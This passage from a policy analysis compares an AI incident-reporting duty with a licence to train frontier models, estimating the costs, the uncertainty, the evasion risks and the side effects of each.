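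The critic could also say that the October guidance already calls for more than the rule does, and that a narrow law might lead companies to stop reporting everything else. If the law raised reporting by only 5 points instead of 25, it would remove about 0.05% of the risk, which the assumed side effects would cancel out. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how long voluntary reporting would last.

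The most damaging criticism is that the bill's legal protection could let a company report an incident quickly and then argue that every document it had prepared for the report was off limits to the state's lawyers. The bill protects only material that the company created solely for the report, and the company remains liable for anything a plaintiff can prove from independent information. But the protection might still have made California's lawsuit against OpenAI harder. A legislature that cared more about accountability than candour could remove the protection, though the reports would then be less informative.

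### A licence to train large models

Requiring a licence to train any model above a compute threshold would be a much stronger rule. None of the three main frontier bills before Congress in December 2026 includes exactly this requirement. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases a model. The draft SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources used to develop them. An analyst would have to write the licensing rule's text, and the grounds for refusing a licence would be the hard part, because officials would be judging a model that doesn't exist yet.

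The threshold could be 10²⁶ operations. The U.S. Congress's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* used this figure, although developers have since found ways to do more with the same amount of computing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

| Part | Reporting duty | Licence to train |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Mostly available in existing proposals | The grounds for refusal are missing |
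| Baseline | Analysts can list existing duties | Analysts must guess which models companies would have trained |
| Steps to lower risk | Analysts can check the early steps within a year | Officials must recognise danger before training |
| Cost | Mainly staff time | Mainly the benefits of AI that arrive late or never |
| Evasion | Victims can reveal missing reports | Companies may hide or split training runs, or move abroad |
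| Side effects | Less monitoring, leaks, weaker accountability | Displacement, concentration and capture |
| Timelines and takeoff | Takeoff speed matters most | Both could reverse the verdict |
| Stricter rule | Shutdown powers, for which a bill exists | A moratorium, whose effects are at least as uncertain |
| Values | A few questions, mostly about secrecy and fairness | Also how to weigh deaths from delay against extinction |
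| Reversing findings | Reports and detection rates | Mostly about models that nobody trained |
| Review date | One year gives useful evidence | Companies may wait for the licence to lapse |
| Interests | Mainly a few large developers | Also their smaller rivals, foreign competitors and AI's users |
| Critique | Can target particular numbers | Can replace almost every number |

The licence and the reporting duty differ most clearly in how uncertain their costs are. Suppose the licence delays AI progress by between three months and a year, and the AI would have prevented between 1% and 50% of deaths during the delay. In Barnett's calculation, about 0.7% of Americans, or 2.4 million people, die each year. With the same value per life, the delay costs between $77 billion and $15 trillion. The top of that range is 200 times the bottom, compared with about seven times for the reporting duty. A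 review after a year would not narrow the range much, because no record would show which deaths an earlier cure would have prevented.

The benefit of a licence is easier to trace in one respect, because a licence works through fewer steps. Suppose the threshold covers 30% to 90% of dangerous training runs, officials would recognise and stop 10% to 70% of those, and nobody else trains a similar model in 20% to 80% of the cases where a run is stopped. The licence would then remove between 0.6% and 50% of the risk. The top of this range is 84 times the bottom, compared with about 8,000 times for the reporting duty, whose effect on safety is less direct and less certain.

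A wrong guess does more damage when the rule is stronger, even though a stronger rule isn't harder to analyse in every part. Suppose displacement, concentration and capture under a licence could together raise the original risk by as much as half. For someone who starts by estimating a 5% risk of extinction, the worst licence would add 2.5 percentage points, while the worst reporting duty in this example would add 0.05. A legislature can pass the reporting duty with poor numbers and correct it after a year. Before passing the licence, it would need much better evidence that officials can recognise a dangerous model in advance and that other developers wouldn't train a similar one.
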